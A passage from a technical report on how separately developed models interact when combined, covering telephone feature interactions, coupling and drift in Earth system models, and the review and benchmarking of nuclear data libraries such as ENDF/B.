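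**Timing** can cause features to fail that would otherwise work. Zave describes a feature that waits until two phones are free and then calls both. Alice and Bob each use it to reach the other. When both phones become free, both copies start calling at about the same time, and each finds a phone engaged. Both wait the same short time and try again, so they can keep failing even though both phones are free between attempts. The tank's failure also depends on timing, since it runs dry only when a peak starts at a low point in the tank's cycle.

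### Why checking pairs does not scale

An assembly of 30 components has 435 pairs. At one working day per pair, one person would need about 21 months to check them all. Checking its 4,060 triples at the same rate would take about 16 years. A library of 1,000 components has nearly 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so its maintainers couldn't check every combination in advance.

Three components can fail together even when every pair of them is safe. Suppose the tank holds 20 m³ and households draw 8 m³ an hour. A shorter tariff block stops the pump for one hour, cleaning the pump's filter stops it for another, and flushing a hydrant takes 8 m³ at once. Any two of these in succession use 16 m³ and leave 4 m³, but all three would use 24 m³, so the tank runs dry. The Second Feature Interaction Contest, held in 2000, encouraged entrants to look for conflicts among three features as well as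 two, but the program that Gorse and colleagues built compares only pairs.

These counts overstate the work if most components are unrelated. Gorse and colleagues point out that real telephone systems have hundreds of features, most of them simple and independent of the rest. Physical components are harder to separate because many share a power supply, a water source or the same staff. Contracts also reduce the work, since thirty components need only thirty proofs and one check of the wiring, however many pairs they form. But these checks cover only the requirements and influences written into the contracts.

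### Remedies and their limits

**Priority rules** state which component wins when two conflict. In Zave's example of features for handling calls to a busy phone, the system applies only the one with the highest priority. Engineers can then add a new feature without editing the old ones, and the interaction is intentional. For the tank, the tariff saver could give way for the rest of the peak once the volume falls to 20 m³. If it resumed as soon as the volume rose above 20 m³, the pump could start and stop repeatedly around that level. The operator would still have half an hour to react, so the tank would still stay between 16 and 93 m³. The saver's specification would have to change to "no electricity at peak times unless the tank is low".

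A priority rule may solve only part of a conflict. In du Bousquet's study, a call to one phone was forwarded to another, and both subscribers paid to see callers' numbers. The number appeared on the first phone, which wasn't ringing, and not on the second. Giving priority to forwarding removed the number from the first phone but didn't make it appear on the second. No fixed ranking works for the car doors either, because unlocking should take priority after a real crash and locking should take priority in a car park. The car would need to detect whether anyone is inside.

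**Restrictive architectures** limit how features can interact. Michael Jackson and Zave designed Distributed Feature Composition, which treats each feature as a separate box and chains together the boxes that a call needs. A box with nothing to do passes signals on unchanged. The order of the chain settles many conflicts. If call blocking comes before voicemail, for example, a blocked caller can't leave a message. The project's web page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, cites a 2010 evaluation based on 12 years of experience and two major telecommunication systems. That is an unusually long period of practical use for this field, although Zave wrote the evaluation herself.

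A chain suits a telephone call, which has two ends, better than a water network, where effects run in every direction. The nearest equivalent for the tank is a controller that alone can switch the pump and takes requests from the operator and the tariff saver. This arrangement fails if an electrician connects the saver directly to the pump's power cable.

**Proofs of non-interference** show that a new component leaves the old requirements true. The tank's contract requires an inflow of at least 8 m³ an hour whenever the volume is 16 m³ or less. Nobody could prove this with the original saver in the model, so a proof checker would reject the assembly. But a proof can't cover a device that is missing from the model or a requirement that nobody wrote down. Gorse and colleagues add that no program can detect every interaction between arbitrarily complex features, so general tools will miss some.

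**Monitoring in operation** means checking for conflicts while the system runs. Calder and colleagues favour it for features from competing companies that don't share details, but detection is useful only if the system can then act on the conflict. Many telephone tools end the call, which does little harm, but engineers can't stop a water supply or a patient's treatment as freely. A monitor for the tank could divide the volume by 8 to estimate the hours of water left, and release the pump if that is less than the rest of the peak. At 20 m³ with three hours of the peak to go, it would release the pump immediately. The monitor has time to act because a tank empties over hours, whereas the driver in the braking example has half a second.

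A library can supply only part of each remedy.

| Remedy | What a library can supply | What the assembler has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | A list of what each component controls, and how it behaves when something overrides it | Decide which goal wins, and change the losing specification |
| Restrictive architecture | Standard interfaces and a ready-made controller for shared equipment | Make sure that nothing bypasses the controller |
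| Proofs of non-interference | Contracts, with proofs that each component meets its own | Write the requirements for the whole, include every device, and prove that the contracts fit together |
| Monitoring | Assumptions and domains of validity that a program can check | Choose the sensors and a safe response |

A library could also publish conflicts that users have found, much as the second contest was meant to produce a catalogue of interactions. Standard data formats would not be enough to prevent conflicts. Calder and colleagues note that components can use the same message format but be built on different assumptions about what a message should cause.

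They also ask who is responsible when features from several companies conflict, and expect social, commercial and possibly legal forces to decide. In the tank example, the pump's manufacturer and the electricity supplier may never hear of each other, and only the water company knows that both products are connected to the same tank.

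## Coupled components in Earth system models

Climate modellers have joined separately developed models for more than thirty years, probably longer than anyone else on this scale. An Earth system model has separate components for the atmosphere, the ocean, sea ice and land. According to *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026), each component solves its own equations with its own grid and time step, and a program called a coupler passes data between them. By 2019, at least 67 user groups had built more than 80 coupled applications with one such coupler, OASIS3-MCT (Valcke, Coquart and colleagues, *2023 OASIS3-MCT Evolution Plan*).

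### One coupling step

The Community Earth System Model (CESM), based at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), uses a coupler called CMEPS. The *Introduction* in CMEPS's documentation describes the operations in a coupling step. They typically run as follows.

1. The coupler collects fields from each component, such as the ocean's surface temperature and the atmosphere's winds.
2. It regrids them, which means converting values from one component's grid to another's.
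3. It calculates the fluxes between air and water, such as heat and evaporation. The sea ice component usually calculates its own exchange with the air.
4. It merges the fluxes from land, water and ice into one value for each atmosphere cell.
5. It averages the fluxes over time for components that exchange data less often, and delivers them.

The regridding has to conserve energy and water. Suppose one atmosphere cell lies over four ocean cells of equal size. The first is land, the second and third are open water, and ice covers half of the fourth. Heat leaves the open water in the last three cells at 80, 100 and 120 watts per square metre (W/m²). CMEPS weights each cell's flux Fᵢ by its share of the area, wᵢ, and by the fraction of it that is open water, fᵢ:

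F = Σ wᵢfᵢFᵢ / Σ wᵢfᵢ

This gives 60/0.625, or 96 W/m². Open water covers 0.625 of the atmosphere cell, so the atmosphere gains 60 W/m² averaged over the whole cell, exactly what the ocean loses. A plain average of the three wet cells would be 100 W/m², and the atmosphere would gain 62.5 W/m², which is 2.5 W/m² more than the ocean loses. If the land gives off 40 W/m² and the ice 16, the merged flux is 60 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.125 × 16 = 72 W/m².

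Two components with identical grids can still lose or create energy. They may calculate the area of the same cell with different formulas, or assume a different size or shape for the Earth. If the atmosphere model treats a cell as 1% larger than the ocean model does, it receives 1% more energy than the ocean gives up. CMEPS corrects this by scaling each flux by the ratio of the areas.

Averaging over time can cause a similar error. Suppose half of an ocean cell is open water for half an hour, and the open water loses 200 W/m². Then the whole cell is open for half an hour and loses 100 W/m². Over the hour, the cell loses 100 W/m² on average. If the coupler averaged the fractions and the fluxes separately and then multiplied the averages, it would get 0.75 × 150 = 112.5 W/m².

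### Coupling frameworks

Most modelling centres now use a coupling framework instead of writing a coupler from scratch. The main frameworks differ in how much they require of a component.

| Framework | How a component joins | What the modeller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Earth System Modeling Framework (ESMF) | The modeller wraps it in standard routines that start, run and stop it | Write the coupling itself, with ESMF's tools for regridding |
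| NUOPC Layer, a set of conventions on top of ESMF | A small "cap" around the code lists the fields it needs and provides, and a generic driver matches them | Write any custom coupling, and judge whether the components suit each other |
| OASIS3-MCT | The modeller adds a few "put" and "get" calls to its code, and a text file sets which fields go where and how often | Order the calls so that no component waits forever for another |
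| CESM's coupler | The earlier version, CPL7, ran all components under one driver in a fixed order. CMEPS, a NUOPC mediator, accepts components with caps | Set the field names and the rules for regridding and merging |

*Coupling technologies for Earth System Modelling* (Valcke, Balaji and colleagues, 2012) noted that ESMF's wrappers alone didn't make components interchangeable, which is why US weather centres added the NUOPC conventions. A NUOPC component should run unchanged in any driver that supplies the fields it needs, and return a helpful message if a field is missing. But *The Earth System Prediction Suite* (Theurich, DeLuca and colleagues, 2016) states that the conventions "cannot guarantee scientific compatibility". OASIS takes a lighter approach. *Development and performance of a new version of the OASIS coupler* (Craig, Valcke and Coquart, 2017) lists low intrusiveness among its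 main design aims. Five of the seven European models in the latest round of international comparisons used OASIS.

These frameworks are relevant to whether a shared library should use one common language or link separate repositories. In 2012 the US National Research Council favoured replacing the various American frameworks with a single one. Theurich and colleagues, who develop ESMF, concluded that this was "unnecessary and arguably undesirable". The frameworks had grown similar enough that a modeller could write a cap, a layer of code that translates between them, usually with minimal changes to the scientific code. However, the coupled programs exchange only numbers, and a library that also exchanged proofs would need closer agreement about what the numbers mean.

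CMEPS connects components by matching the standard names of their fields, but its developers maintain a separate dictionary of these names for each of the three applications it supports.

Regridding is easier to share, because anyone can test it by regridding a known mathematical function. In one benchmark, Valcke's group tested five algorithms on four functions and seven pairs of grids from real models. SCRIP, the library OASIS had relied on, had problems near the poles for some grids and algorithms, while three newer libraries did well. *Evaluation of preCICE (version 3.3.0) in an Earth System Model Regridding Benchmark* (2025) applies the same test to preCICE, a general-purpose coupler used well beyond climate science.

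### Drift and flux adjustment

A coupled model can conserve energy where its components meet and still produce an unrealistic climate. Modellers usually test an atmosphere model with sea temperatures taken from observations, so the sea can't warm however much heat it receives. They test an ocean model under prescribed surface conditions. Once they connect the two, the sea temperatures and surface conditions are no longer prescribed, and the simulated climate can drift away from the real one even when outside influences stay constant.

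An error of 1 W/m² in the heat entering the ocean is small compared with the 240 W/m² or so of sunlight the Earth absorbs, but it would warm a column of water 3,700 metres deep by about 0.2 °C a century. If the heat stayed in the top 100 metres, that layer would warm by nearly 0.08 °C a year until it lost enough extra heat to offset the error.

Early modellers responded with flux adjustment. They estimated the difference between the calculated flux at each place and the flux needed to hold today's climate steady, then added that difference as a constant. If a patch of ocean needs 100 W/m² to keep its observed temperature but the atmosphere model supplies only 90, the adjustment adds 10. If extra carbon dioxide later raises the model's flux to 94, the ocean receives 104, so the adjustment preserves the change of 4.

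Modellers made these adjustments because a model with large errors in its present climate may also respond wrongly to carbon dioxide, as *The climate response to CO2 of the Hadley Centre coupled AOGCM* (1997) explains. Without adjustment, they could trust a run only until it had drifted too far, so they could not study the slow ocean changes that interested them most. But the added heat and water had no physical source. In *Effect of Flux Adjustments on Interannual and Decadal Variability*, Duffy, Covey and Bell described a vigorous debate about whether adjustments distorted other behaviour, such as natural climate variability. If the missing 10 W/m² came from badly modelled clouds, the change of 4 W/m² might be wrong as well.

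Modellers dropped flux adjustments as their components improved. The UK's Hadley Centre adjusted its HadCM2 model but not its successor, HadCM3, whose finer ocean grid carried heat more realistically. HadCM3 ran for over 400 years with a trend in average sea surface temperature below 0.009 °C a century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Climate Change 2001* compared the two models. HadCM2 had the smallest errors in sea surface temperature, but only because its makers had chosen the adjustments to minimise them, so the unadjusted HadCM3 was better evidence that modellers understood the climate.

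The IPCC also showed results from HadCM2 without its adjustments. Because the model was designed to work with them, it settled into a different climate, with errors that came from complex feedbacks.

Modellers replaced flux adjustments with tuning, in which they change uncertain parameters inside a component, often in its clouds, until the coupled model stays close to the observed climate. Before coupling, it is useful to calculate how much heat and fresh water the atmosphere model implicitly requires the ocean to carry towards the poles. If the ocean model carries a different amount, the coupled model is likely to drift. This mismatch matters more than the size of the flux errors at individual places. Tuning is more defensible than a constant flux because the parameters represent real processes, but it can still hide one component's error by offsetting it with an error in another.

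### Energy and water that still leak

Drift has become smaller but has not disappeared. *A mass and energy conservation analysis of drift in the CMIP6 ensemble*, by Irving, Hobbs and colleagues, examines models from the fifth and sixth rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. In most models, drift in the ocean's total heat and mass was a small but non-negligible fraction of the recent historical trend. Drift was much larger in the flows of energy and water that should add up to those totals, which indicates substantial leakage. After drift was removed, energy budgets roughly balanced in most models, but the atmosphere's moisture budget did not balance in any. The newer models did better than the older ones on some measures and worse on others.

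Some energy leaks come from how models define energy. *Conservation of Dry Air, Water, and Energy in CAM* (Harrop, Pritchard and colleagues, 2022) examines CESM's atmosphere component, in which water vapour has internal, potential and kinetic energy but liquid water and ice don't. When vapour condenses, the model keeps only the latent heat and loses the rest, and a "fixer" compensates for the loss over the whole globe. The US Department of Energy's E3SM model has another fixer because its atmosphere and ocean define energy differently. On the project page *Conservation of mass, energy, and water*, E3SM's developers say the goal should be to remove it eventually. With such a mismatch, energy is lost between components even if their field names match and the regridding is exact.

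The makers of the French model CNRM-CM6-1 treated conservation as a design goal in order to limit long-term drift (Voldoire and colleagues, 2019).

### Shared code and related results

Many Earth system models share components. NEMO, a European ocean model, is part of EC-Earth and of the two main French climate models. EC-Earth's atmosphere comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). NCAR and two centres of the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, jointly develop CMEPS, which passes data between model components. A CESM presentation lists caps, the code that connects a model to the coupling system, for atmosphere codes from both institutions and for ocean and sea ice codes that either could use.

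Sharing code between models saves work, but it makes their agreement less informative. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traces how models descend from one another. It covers 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP rounds 3, 5 or 6, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. It follows the code for atmospheric physics because clouds are thought to contribute most to the uncertainty about how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

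"Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity" identifies 12 main families of climate models and finds that models in the same family often have similar climate properties. The family named after NCAR's early atmosphere model, CCM, had 3 configurations in the third round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth, according to a draft of the paper's supplement (2022). Giving less weight to models with many relatives removed part of the difference in warming between the fifth and sixth rounds, so that part was due to a change in which families had submitted the most models.

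Suppose one family has 30 models that predict 4 °C of warming, and two other families have 5 models each that predict 3 °C. The plain average is 3.75 °C, while weighting the families equally gives 3.33 °C. If models within a family were identical and families were independent, the plain average would be about as reliable as an average of 1.7 independent models (one divided by the sum of the squared family shares).

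The number of effectively independent models could be higher than the 12 families, because relatives can differ a great deal after years of separate development, or lower, because separate families may share observations or other components. For example, two models that both contain NEMO can belong to different families, since the genealogy follows atmospheric physics alone. Code ancestry also can't show how alike the models' results are, so Kuma and colleagues present their method as a complement to methods that group models by their output.

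### Machine-learned components

Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE2-NEMO*, tested whether a machine-learned emulator of the atmosphere could replace a conventional atmosphere model. They coupled the emulator, ACE2, to the ocean model NEMO without retraining ACE2. ACE2 was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on ECMWF's model and observations. On its own, it runs stably for thousands of simulated years.

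The two components didn't work together at first. ACE2 doesn't predict evaporation, the wind's push on the water or snowfall, so the team calculated the first two with standard formulas and treated all precipitation at or below 273 K as snow. In early tests, sea ice grew without limit. The global sea level also fell by about 1 metre a year, partly because the rivers followed a fixed yearly pattern that didn't respond to ACE2's rainfall. The team made NEMO cancel the global imbalance of fresh water at every step. Over the ice, ACE2's heat fluxes often went in the wrong direction for the temperature difference, so the team replaced them with a textbook formula. They also removed some heat fluxes near icy coasts, where large values had crashed the model.

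These repairs resemble the old flux adjustments, though most impose a physical rule instead of a fitted constant. With the repairs, the model ran stably for at least a century and produced realistic average patterns of rainfall and temperature.

ACE2-NEMO was less successful at reproducing change. Its El Niño, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, was very weak and statistically indistinguishable from random fluctuations with some memory. Winds responded too little to differences in sea temperature. They were also weak when ACE2 ran with sea temperatures from EC-Earth, so the connection to NEMO probably wasn't the cause. In runs with historical carbon dioxide levels, the model kept pace with EC-Earth until about 1980. Between 1980 and 2010 the air near the surface warmed by about 0.75 °C in EC-Earth and ERA5, but in ACE2-NEMO the warming flattened and the sea surface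 cooled. The sunlight reaching the ocean in ACE2 fell too fast, possibly because ACE2 had learned to exaggerate the effect of clouds. ACE2 also has no input for air pollution particles, whose levels changed considerably in those decades.

Antonio and colleagues contrast this with SamudrACE (2025), whose makers trained an atmosphere emulator and an ocean emulator separately and then fine-tuned them together. SamudrACE has a realistic El Niño feedback, which Antonio and colleagues suggest may come from the joint training. Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the version they ran was trained on another climate model's output and had a different ocean. If they are right, machine-learned components need retuning after coupling, as hand-written ones do.

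### Implications for formal components

A formal library could adopt the coupler's rules almost unchanged. The proof that the heat an ocean loses equals the heat an atmosphere gains is short algebra, and it could be done once in Lean for any pair of overlapping grids. The list of fields in a NUOPC cap is close to the first half of a contract. A formal version could also define energy precisely, so that the checker would reject an atmosphere model that counts only the energy of vapour if the ocean model's contract also counts the energy of rain.

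Contracts about accuracy would be harder to write. In the tank, every component had limits that held whatever the others did, but the climate stays stable mainly through feedback between components. For example, warmer water gives off more heat, and the amount depends on the air above it. A contract limiting an atmosphere model's error to 1 W/m² in either direction would be demanding, but without a guarantee about that feedback it would still allow the full depth of the ocean to drift by up to 0.2 °C a century, about twenty times the limit on HadCM3's surface trend. Modellers learned that HadCM3 was stable by running the coupled model for centuries, and testing each component separately could not have replaced that run.

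The limits of ACE2's training data are easier to express in a contract, which could state the range of sea temperatures in the data. A program could then raise a warning when NEMO supplied a temperature outside that range. But the warning would probably not have revealed the weak winds, which are a fault in how ACE2 responds to the ocean.

Tuning also makes components harder to reuse. A modeller who adjusts the cloud parameters of an atmosphere model until it works with one ocean model has made a new version, and proofs or measurements that depend on the old parameters no longer apply. The new version may also work worse with a different ocean model. A library would have to publish tuned components with a record of the components they were tuned with, much as the FAA's letters tie a software component's acceptance to a particular aircraft project.

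## Nuclear data libraries as shared safety-critical models

When nuclear engineers design a reactor, a fuel store or a shipping cask, they calculate what neutrons will do in it, and most of them take the physics from one of a few shared libraries. Climate modellers can retune an atmosphere model each time they connect it to a different ocean model, but nuclear engineers try to avoid retuning for each design because it is expensive. Their libraries are the closest working example of what advocates of a formal library propose, because many organisations rely on the same versioned, reviewed description of part of the world for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. The libraries contain numbers but no proofs, so they are not formal world models in the full sense.

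Most of the numbers in a nuclear data library are cross sections. A cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to react with a passing neutron in a particular way, such as by splitting (fission) or absorbing the neutron without splitting (capture). The cross section depends strongly on the neutron's energy. Fission releases neutrons with about 2 million electronvolts (MeV) each, and in most power reactors water slows them to well under 1 electronvolt (eV).

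### From a measurement to a reactor calculation

Nobre, Capote and colleagues (2025), in *ENDF/B-VIII.1*, document the current American library. The cross section for capture in plutonium-239 took roughly this route into it and from there into use:

1. Experimenters at Los Alamos National Laboratory measured how many captures occur for each fission, at many neutron energies, with an uncertainty of about 4%.
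2. Evaluators, the specialists who decide which values a library should recommend, retrieved older measurements of the same ratio from EXFOR, an international database. They used twelve data sets from 1962 to 1977 and rejected three. They multiplied each ratio by the latest fission cross section, so the old experiments benefited from newer fission data.
3. The evaluators combined these results with a calculation from nuclear theory.
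4. They stored the recommended values and their uncertainties in ENDF-6, a text format from the era of punched cards. Code numbers on each line identify the material, the kind of data and the reaction. Capture in plutonium-239 is material 9437, file 3, reaction 102.
5. A program such as NJOY converts the file into a form that simulations can read. It also adjusts the cross section for the temperature of the fuel.
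6. A transport code such as MCNP follows millions of simulated neutrons through a model of the actual object, and draws at random where each one collides and what happens next.

The most important result for safety is the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. At k = 1 the chain reaction just sustains itself, and engineers call the system critical. A power reactor runs at k = 1, but a storage rack must stay below 1.

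In step 3, the evaluators give more weight to whichever source is more certain. Suppose that theory predicts 100 with an uncertainty of 30, and an experiment gives 120 with an uncertainty of 5. If each counts in proportion to one over its uncertainty squared, the combined value is

(100/30² + 120/5²) / (1/30² + 1/5²) ≈ 119.5

so the experiment determines nearly everything. The real method also allows for errors that experiments share. For plutonium capture, the evaluators assigned each data set a 3% error of its own and a further 3% common to all of them. Averaging thirteen sets would shrink the separate errors to about 0.8%, but the common 3% would remain. The Gaia Network's simple pooling would miss this distinction. The final uncertainty is about 4% for slower neutrons, between 0.005 and 0.1 MeV, but rises to 10% at 1 MeV and 20% at 5 MeV.

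### The libraries and their reviewers

| Library | Who runs it | Latest release |
|---|---|---|
| ENDF/B | The Cross Section Evaluation Working Group (CSEWG), a collaboration formed in 1968 and centred on US national laboratories | ENDF/B-VIII.1 (2024) |
| JEFF | Countries that take part in the Data Bank of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of the OECD | JEFF-4.0 (June 2025) |
| JENDL | The Japan Atomic Energy Agency | JENDL-5 (2021), with updates since |

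Governments pay for most of this work, mainly through national laboratories. The JEFF project brings experimenters, evaluators and users together twice a year, according to OECD NEA's *Next steps after the release of JEFF 4.0 Nuclear Data Library*.

For ENDF/B-VIII.1, CSEWG moved its review online. An evaluator uploads a file to a shared repository, where automated tests check its format and whether the processing programs can read it. At least one other expert must then review the file before it moves to the next stage, and a separate group tests the assembled library against experiments. Outsiders can't read the reviews because the sponsors restrict access to the repository, but CSEWG publishes a log of the changes.

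The checks caught several errors before release. One table of uncertainties for plutonium-239 combined contributions from three institutes, and a test of its mathematical properties exposed a mistake in joining them. In another case, the library gave the number of neutrons per uranium-235 fission a smaller uncertainty than that of the californium standard against which most experimenters had measured it. No test of internal consistency would find that fault, so the reviewers compared each uncertainty with those of the standards.

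The libraries are not fully independent of each other. ENDF/B-VIII.1 took some of its fluorine data from JENDL-5. OECD NEA's *JEFF-4.0 nuclear data library is now available* reports that JEFF-4.0 includes many evaluations from TENDL, a library generated largely automatically.

### Criticality benchmarks

The main test of a library is a critical experiment, in which people assemble fissile material until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The true k is then 1, so if the calculated k differs, there is an error in the data, the program or the description of the experiment.

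The US Department of Energy began a project in 1992 to turn such experiments into benchmarks that anyone can calculate, and the NEA adopted it in 1995. According to OECD NEA's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP)*, an evaluator checks the original records, if possible with the people who did the experiment, and works out how much each uncertain dimension or material could change k. The evaluator then writes a description in a standard format and calculates the experiment with standard programs.

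An international group reviews the result. In April 2025 it approved eight evaluations on condition that their authors resolved its comments, as Percher, Bess and colleagues report in *Status of the International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project*. Seven of the eight appeared in the 2025 edition of OECD NEA's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook*, which has more than 84,000 pages and describes 5,184 critical, near-critical or subcritical arrangements. Users must request access again for each edition.

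Two of the best-known benchmarks, both at Los Alamos in the 1950s, are Godiva, a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium, and Jezebel, a nearly spherical lump of plutonium. Because they contain almost nothing else, they test the data for uranium-235 and plutonium-239 almost in isolation. No water slows the neutrons, so the tests mostly cover energies from 0.01 to 5 MeV. Neither benchmark provides much evidence about slow neutrons, water or steel. Experimenters know k to about 0.0010 for Godiva and 0.0013 for Jezebel.

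A benchmark can also be wrong. *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (2019) points out that k is very sensitive to the shape of the material and that evaluators can make mistakes when they copy old dimensions. Nobody can repeat the measurement for most of these experiments, because the apparatus no longer exists or works. Reviewers do revise old entries where the equipment survives. New measurements of Flattop, an assembly with a uranium core, led them to change its expected k and geometry for the 2024 edition.

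### From a calculated k to a safety limit

Suppose a company wants to store a solution of fissile material in tanks. Its analysts first calculate k for critical experiments with similar solutions, and the results average 0.995 although the true values are 1. A tank for which the program gives 0.995 could therefore be critical. The analysts subtract this bias of 0.005, then 0.010 for the uncertainty in the bias, and then an administrative margin of 0.050 for errors that the comparison didn't reveal:

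1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.050 = 0.935

A tank with a calculated k of 0.93 passes and one with 0.94 does not, although both are almost certainly subcritical. If the program had calculated k above 1 for the experiments, analysts would normally not raise the limit.

The limit applies to one program, one version of the library and one kind of system. Nobre and colleagues found that a more exact treatment of how neutrons scatter from hot, heavy nuclei changed the calculated k of reactor fuel by about 0.002 with the same library. Analysts also need to show that the benchmarks resemble the tanks. One common index compares how errors in the cross sections would affect the two systems, so it depends on the uncertainties in the library. ENDF/B-VIII.1 changed those uncertainties, so for stores of used fuel, experiments with low-enriched uranium now count as more similar than before, and experiments with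 mixed plutonium and uranium as less similar. A new release can therefore change which experiments an analyst may rely on.

### How two wrong cross sections can give the right answer

Each critical experiment yields essentially one number, and many different sets of cross sections can reproduce it. Suppose that in a small metal sphere each fission releases 3 neutrons, and that 100 of every 300 neutrons cause another fission while the rest escape or are captured. Then k is exactly 1. A library might give only 2.94 neutrons per fission, which is 2% too few, but also underestimate how easily neutrons escape, so that 102 of every 300 cause fission. The calculated k is then 2.94 × 102/300, or 0.9996, which agrees with the experiment.

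Hardly any neutrons escape from a large tank of solution, so the second error has little effect. If the number of neutrons per fission is still 2% too low, so is k. A tank with a calculated k at the limit of 0.935 would have an actual k of about 0.954. The 0.015 set aside for the bias and its uncertainty would not quite cover the difference, so the administrative margin would have to cover the rest. The error would show up in benchmarks with similar solutions but not in benchmarks with metal spheres.

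Errors in nuclear data have sometimes cancelled each other since the beginning of nuclear engineering. In April 1943 Robert Oppenheimer estimated that 4 kg of plutonium would be critical inside a thick layer of uranium, and modern calculations give the same figure. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) attributes the agreement to luck, because his errors in the fission cross section and in the number of neutrons per fission cancelled.

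Modern libraries can also agree on a result only because differences in their data cancel out. *Nuclear Data Needs and Capabilities for Applications* (2015) describes a study in which Eric Bauge replaced the parts of a French evaluation of plutonium-239, one at a time, with those of the American evaluation. Both complete evaluations gave the same k for Jezebel, but single replacements shifted it substantially.

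Tuning makes such errors harder to notice. The evaluators of ENDF/B-VIII.1 raised the number of neutrons per plutonium fission by up to 0.1% between 1.5 and 4 MeV to make the calculated k of Jezebel exactly 1. The measured neutron number is uncertain by about 0.5%, so the change was well within experimental error. CSEWG had made a similar adjustment in ENDF/B-VIII.0, yet that library's capture cross section for plutonium-239 was almost 20% below the new one at around 0.8 MeV. If the new value is right, other errors in the older file must have compensated for the missing captures. Nobre and colleagues also calculate that the stated uncertainties in the plutonium data, combined, would leave Jezebel's k uncertain by about 0.011. That is eight times the uncertainty of the experiment, so the exact match is no evidence that the individual cross sections are equally accurate.

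### The burnup error in ENDF/B-VIII.0

As uranium fuel in a power reactor absorbs neutrons, some of it turns into plutonium-239, so errors in the plutonium data have more effect as the fuel ages. ENDF/B-VIII.0 contained better physics than its predecessor, ENDF/B-VII.1, and did well on many criticality benchmarks. But shortly after its release, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that calculations using it overestimated how much reactivity fuel loses with use. The results differed by about 0.005 in reactivity from those of ENDF/B-VII.1, which agreed well with operating reactors. Companies use these calculations to decide how long a reactor can run between refuellings, and Nobre and colleagues write that the industry could not accept the new library without expensive adjustment.

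Much of the problem lay in the ratio of captures to fissions in plutonium-239 between 0.1 and 1 eV. The table compares that ratio with two test results, the k of used reactor fuel and the average k of 158 experiments with plutonium solutions. The second should be 1.

| Version | Captures per fission, 0.1 to 1 eV | k of reactor fuel during use | Average k of plutonium solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
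| ENDF/B-VII.1 | 0.624 | Reference | 1.0045 |
| ENDF/B-VIII.0 | 0.633 | About 0.005 lower | 1.0000 |
| First test version of ENDF/B-VIII.1 | 0.653 | Up to 0.006 lower | Not given |
| ENDF/B-VIII.1 | 0.623 | Nearly the same | 1.0024 |

For the first test version, the developers concentrated on criticality benchmarks and paid little attention to burnup, and the ratio moved further in the wrong direction. They then chose resonance parameters that brought the ratio back to its value in ENDF/B-VII.1.

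Matching the test on used reactor fuel requires more neutrons per slow fission, while matching the test on solutions requires fewer. The evaluators compromised on 2.855, which is 0.6% below the recommended standard of 2.872 ± 0.012. ENDF/B-VIII.0 had a nearly perfect average for the solutions, but it used an older estimate of the energies of neutrons from slow fission. The newer estimate is 30,000 eV lower on average, which raises the calculated k. The older library's good average therefore seems to have depended partly on a wrong energy spectrum. That average also hid a spread of about 0.005 between solutions, which all three released versions share and which Nobre and colleagues consider too high. They ask for new measurements of the spectrum and of the number of neutrons below 5 eV.

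### What CIELO and newer experiments did about it

Evaluators can expose compensating errors by adding tests that depend on the same cross sections in different proportions. They can also pool their expertise, as in the CIELO project, where evaluators from several countries produced joint files for a few of the most important nuclides. ENDF/B-VIII.0 adopted the project's results.

During testing of ENDF/B-VIII.0, calculations with its iron file underestimated the number of fast neutrons getting through thick iron shells by 30%. CSEWG adopted the file anyway, recognising that it would need correction. A radiation shield designed with that file could let through more neutrons than its designers expected. INDEN, a network coordinated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, has since produced a new evaluation, which ENDF/B-VIII.1 uses. The two libraries do about equally well on criticality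 benchmarks containing iron or steel, so those experiments could not have revealed the fault. To test the new iron and chromium files in thick material, Nobre and colleagues used an experiment at Řež in Czechia, where researchers put a neutron source inside a half-metre cube of stainless steel and measured the neutrons that leaked out.

Fluorine is a better example of experiments leading to a correction. Researchers at Los Alamos built an assembly called CURIE from uranium plates separated by Teflon, which contains fluorine. ENDF/B-VIII.0 overestimated CURIE's k by about 0.017. A machine-learning analysis of about 1,000 benchmarks also pointed to fluorine, specifically to collisions in which a neutron loses energy by exciting the nucleus. Several libraries, including ENDF/B-VIII.0 and JENDL-5, had followed one experiment that measured this process relative to iron, which specialists don't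 recommend as a reference. Another experiment, whose simultaneous measurement on lithium agreed well with a proposed standard, gave values up to 30% lower. Using these lower values, along with other changes to the fluorine file, reduced the calculated k by more than 0.010. The new file also agreed best with separate measurements at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute of how Teflon scatters neutrons, although no library reproduced all of the backward scattering.

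Percher and colleagues report that new benchmarks increasingly come from experiments designed to fill such gaps. Recent ones cover intermediate neutron energies and materials such as chlorine, hafnium and tantalum.

Evaluators could instead use an algorithm to adjust all the cross sections at once to fit the benchmarks. In August 2021, more than two-thirds of those at a CSEWG session voted against doing this for ENDF/B-VIII.1, partly because the resulting library might be valid only for systems like those it was fitted to. Adjustment by hand has a similar weakness. Evaluators have often not documented which benchmarks they used, so a company may unknowingly validate its calculation with an experiment that was already used to adjust the data. CSEWG now recommends that evaluators record these adjustments where possible.

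### Which conditions other fields could meet

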